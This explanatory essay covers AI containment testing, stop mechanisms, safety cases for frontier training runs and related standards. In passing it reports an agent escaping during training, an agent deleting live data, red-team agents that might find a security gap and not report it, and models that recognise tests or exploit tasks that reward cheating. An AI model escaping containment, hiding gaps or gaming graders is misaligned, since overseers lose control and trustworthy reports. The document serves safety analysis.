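People can't repeat all these tests after every change to a large network. In its August plan, OpenAI proposed using its own models to regularly check the security rules of its research systems, including software, settings and supporting services. It also planned automated probers, which repeatedly try actions the rules should prevent, and tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate program needs to touch.

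The September guidelines extended this to every service a model could reach during training, such as a stored copy of the internet. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the attackers would be checkpoints (saved versions of the models in training), after an analysis of whether using them was safe. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the practice as continuous. Teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from.

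This test suits an adversary that improves every few months, because the attacking agents improve at the same pace. It would also catch an ordinary wrong setting within hours, if the agents run that often. But finding no gaps is weak evidence that the safeguard would stop a later, stronger model. The agents may also overlook the same routes, since they come from one company and had similar training, and one of them could find a gap and fail to report it. Outside testers and fixed scripts would reduce both problems. A company should also plant a known gap now and then and check that the agents report it, as Boeing did when it tested a sensor it knew was misaligned.

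Stopping a run is easier to measure than containing it. ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, reports that OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that halts further output from research models within 35 seconds of a stop command. It is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research project having its own shutdown. Staff should verify the 35-second figure by stopping randomly chosen runs and timing them, because the automatic shutdown failed in September. Even if every run stops within 35 seconds, that limit is longer than the nine seconds the deletion at PocketOS took.

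### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. The diagram looks like a fault tree, but it works down from a claim to the reasons for believing it.

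Suppose the software company wants to claim that its agent will delete live data less than once in ten years.

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes at most 20 wrong deletions a year | Last year's logs | A new model or new tasks |
| Permissions make 18 of them impossible | A test of every permission setting | A stray credential with more power |
| The gate misses at most one in 100 of the others | 300 varied test deletions, all blocked | The deletions that permissions allow are harder than those in the test |
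| The gate blocks everything when it breaks | Fault injection | A kind of crash that nobody tried |

If two wrong deletions reach the gate each year and the gate misses at most one in 100, the agent deletes live data at most 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years.

The last column matters most. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the agent can find a stray credential that bypasses both the permissions and the gate, in which case all 20 wrong deletions succeed. The expected number is then

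0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 20 ≈ 1.02 a year,

about 50 times the figure in the argument. Ten thousand more tests of the gate would barely change this. An afternoon spent searching the agent's machine for credentials might. A good safety case shows people where to look next, which a list of test results does not.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to the most capable AI models, and argued that their developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The UK AI Security Institute gives an example of how a safety case could help after release. When someone publishes a way around a model's safeguards, the response team can check whether the safety case already covers it, and so whether the existing safeguards are enough.

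### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, eight days after an agent had escaped during training, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and a grader rewards good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected behaviour.

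The documents would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would look for flawed tasks that reward cheating, track how often a model recognises a test, and block the run if that rate reached a threshold. They would keep records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can edit, as The Indian Express reports. If nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. This reverses the August rule, which let a run continue if the alert went to a silent phone.

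The fullest account of the management rules comes from Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. After the team writes its safety case, a colleague looks for holes in the argument and separately estimates the risk in a written dissent, which the team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims, and the company needs a plan to pause every affected run if a new discovery, such as a software flaw, invalidates the case.

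The vetoes work like redundant channels, any one of which can trigger the safe action. But the people who hold them work for the same company and feel the same pressure to release a model, so the vetoes could easily fail together. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, suggests also giving vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that people at one level of management don't hold them all.

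Mowshowitz calls the proposal a good aspirational list and far better than current practice, but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced systems. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Counting blocked attempts is also necessary for measuring reliability, because a company that records only the failures can't calculate what share of attempts get past its safeguards.

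The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. OpenAI wrote in November that it had introduced safety cases and that models and safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and then to the public.

### The danger of "paper safety"

Before OpenAI published its proposal, Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York published a critique of safety cases written by AI alignment researchers. Their main complaint is that the researchers usually write these cases after development and argue that a model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers do test engines, for example by firing birds at them, but an aircraft is safe mainly because of decisions made throughout its design. A safety case should therefore begin with the first design decisions and continue until the system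 goes out of use.

Feakins and colleagues also object to writing a separate safety case for each stage of training, because a decision at one stage affects the risks at the next. In one published template, they found evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim, so a reader could not see why the evidence, even if good, was enough.

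Critics warn that a safety case may be only "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision somebody has already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who wrote the aircraft's recent safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe.

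Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the July attack, has a more basic objection. He argues that writing a safety case makes people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that preparing a safety case properly includes collecting evidence about risks throughout development. That is fair as an ideal, but people who have to argue that a system is safe will still tend to look for evidence that it is. OpenAI's written dissent is a sensible remedy, provided its author's career doesn't depend on the training team.

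The proposal meets part of the York critique because it applies during training and not just before release, but it still singles out one stage. The comparison with aircraft is also limited, because engineers choose the shape of a wing but not most of what a neural network learns. It holds better for the sandbox, the permissions and the stop command, which people do design, so a developer has little excuse for assessing them less carefully than an aircraft maker would.

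### Standards for AI in safety functions

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions artificial intelligence mainly as a technique for correcting faults, and recommends against it at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. The standard was not written with machine learning in mind, so it offers little help to an engineer who wants a neural network to trigger an emergency stop.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is a first attempt to fill the gap. It distinguishes between AI that carries out a safety function, AI that helps engineers develop one, and AI that is outside the function but can affect it. An agent behind an action gate belongs in the last group, because its mistakes create the demands on the gate.

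The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first. They are not enough for the second, but engineers can name the properties the system needs and find methods to achieve them. For the third, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. A small network with a few well-understood inputs might fit the second class, while a large language model that evaluates arbitrary commands looks much more like the third.

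TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to cover requirements, guidance and examples in separate parts, but it was still in draft in 2025. It is a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard and which bodies such as ISO use when a field is still developing.

Companies can cite ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and audits. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists it among the standards that inform the company's approach. The standard sets no limit on how often a safeguard may fail, so certification can't replace testing the safeguard itself.
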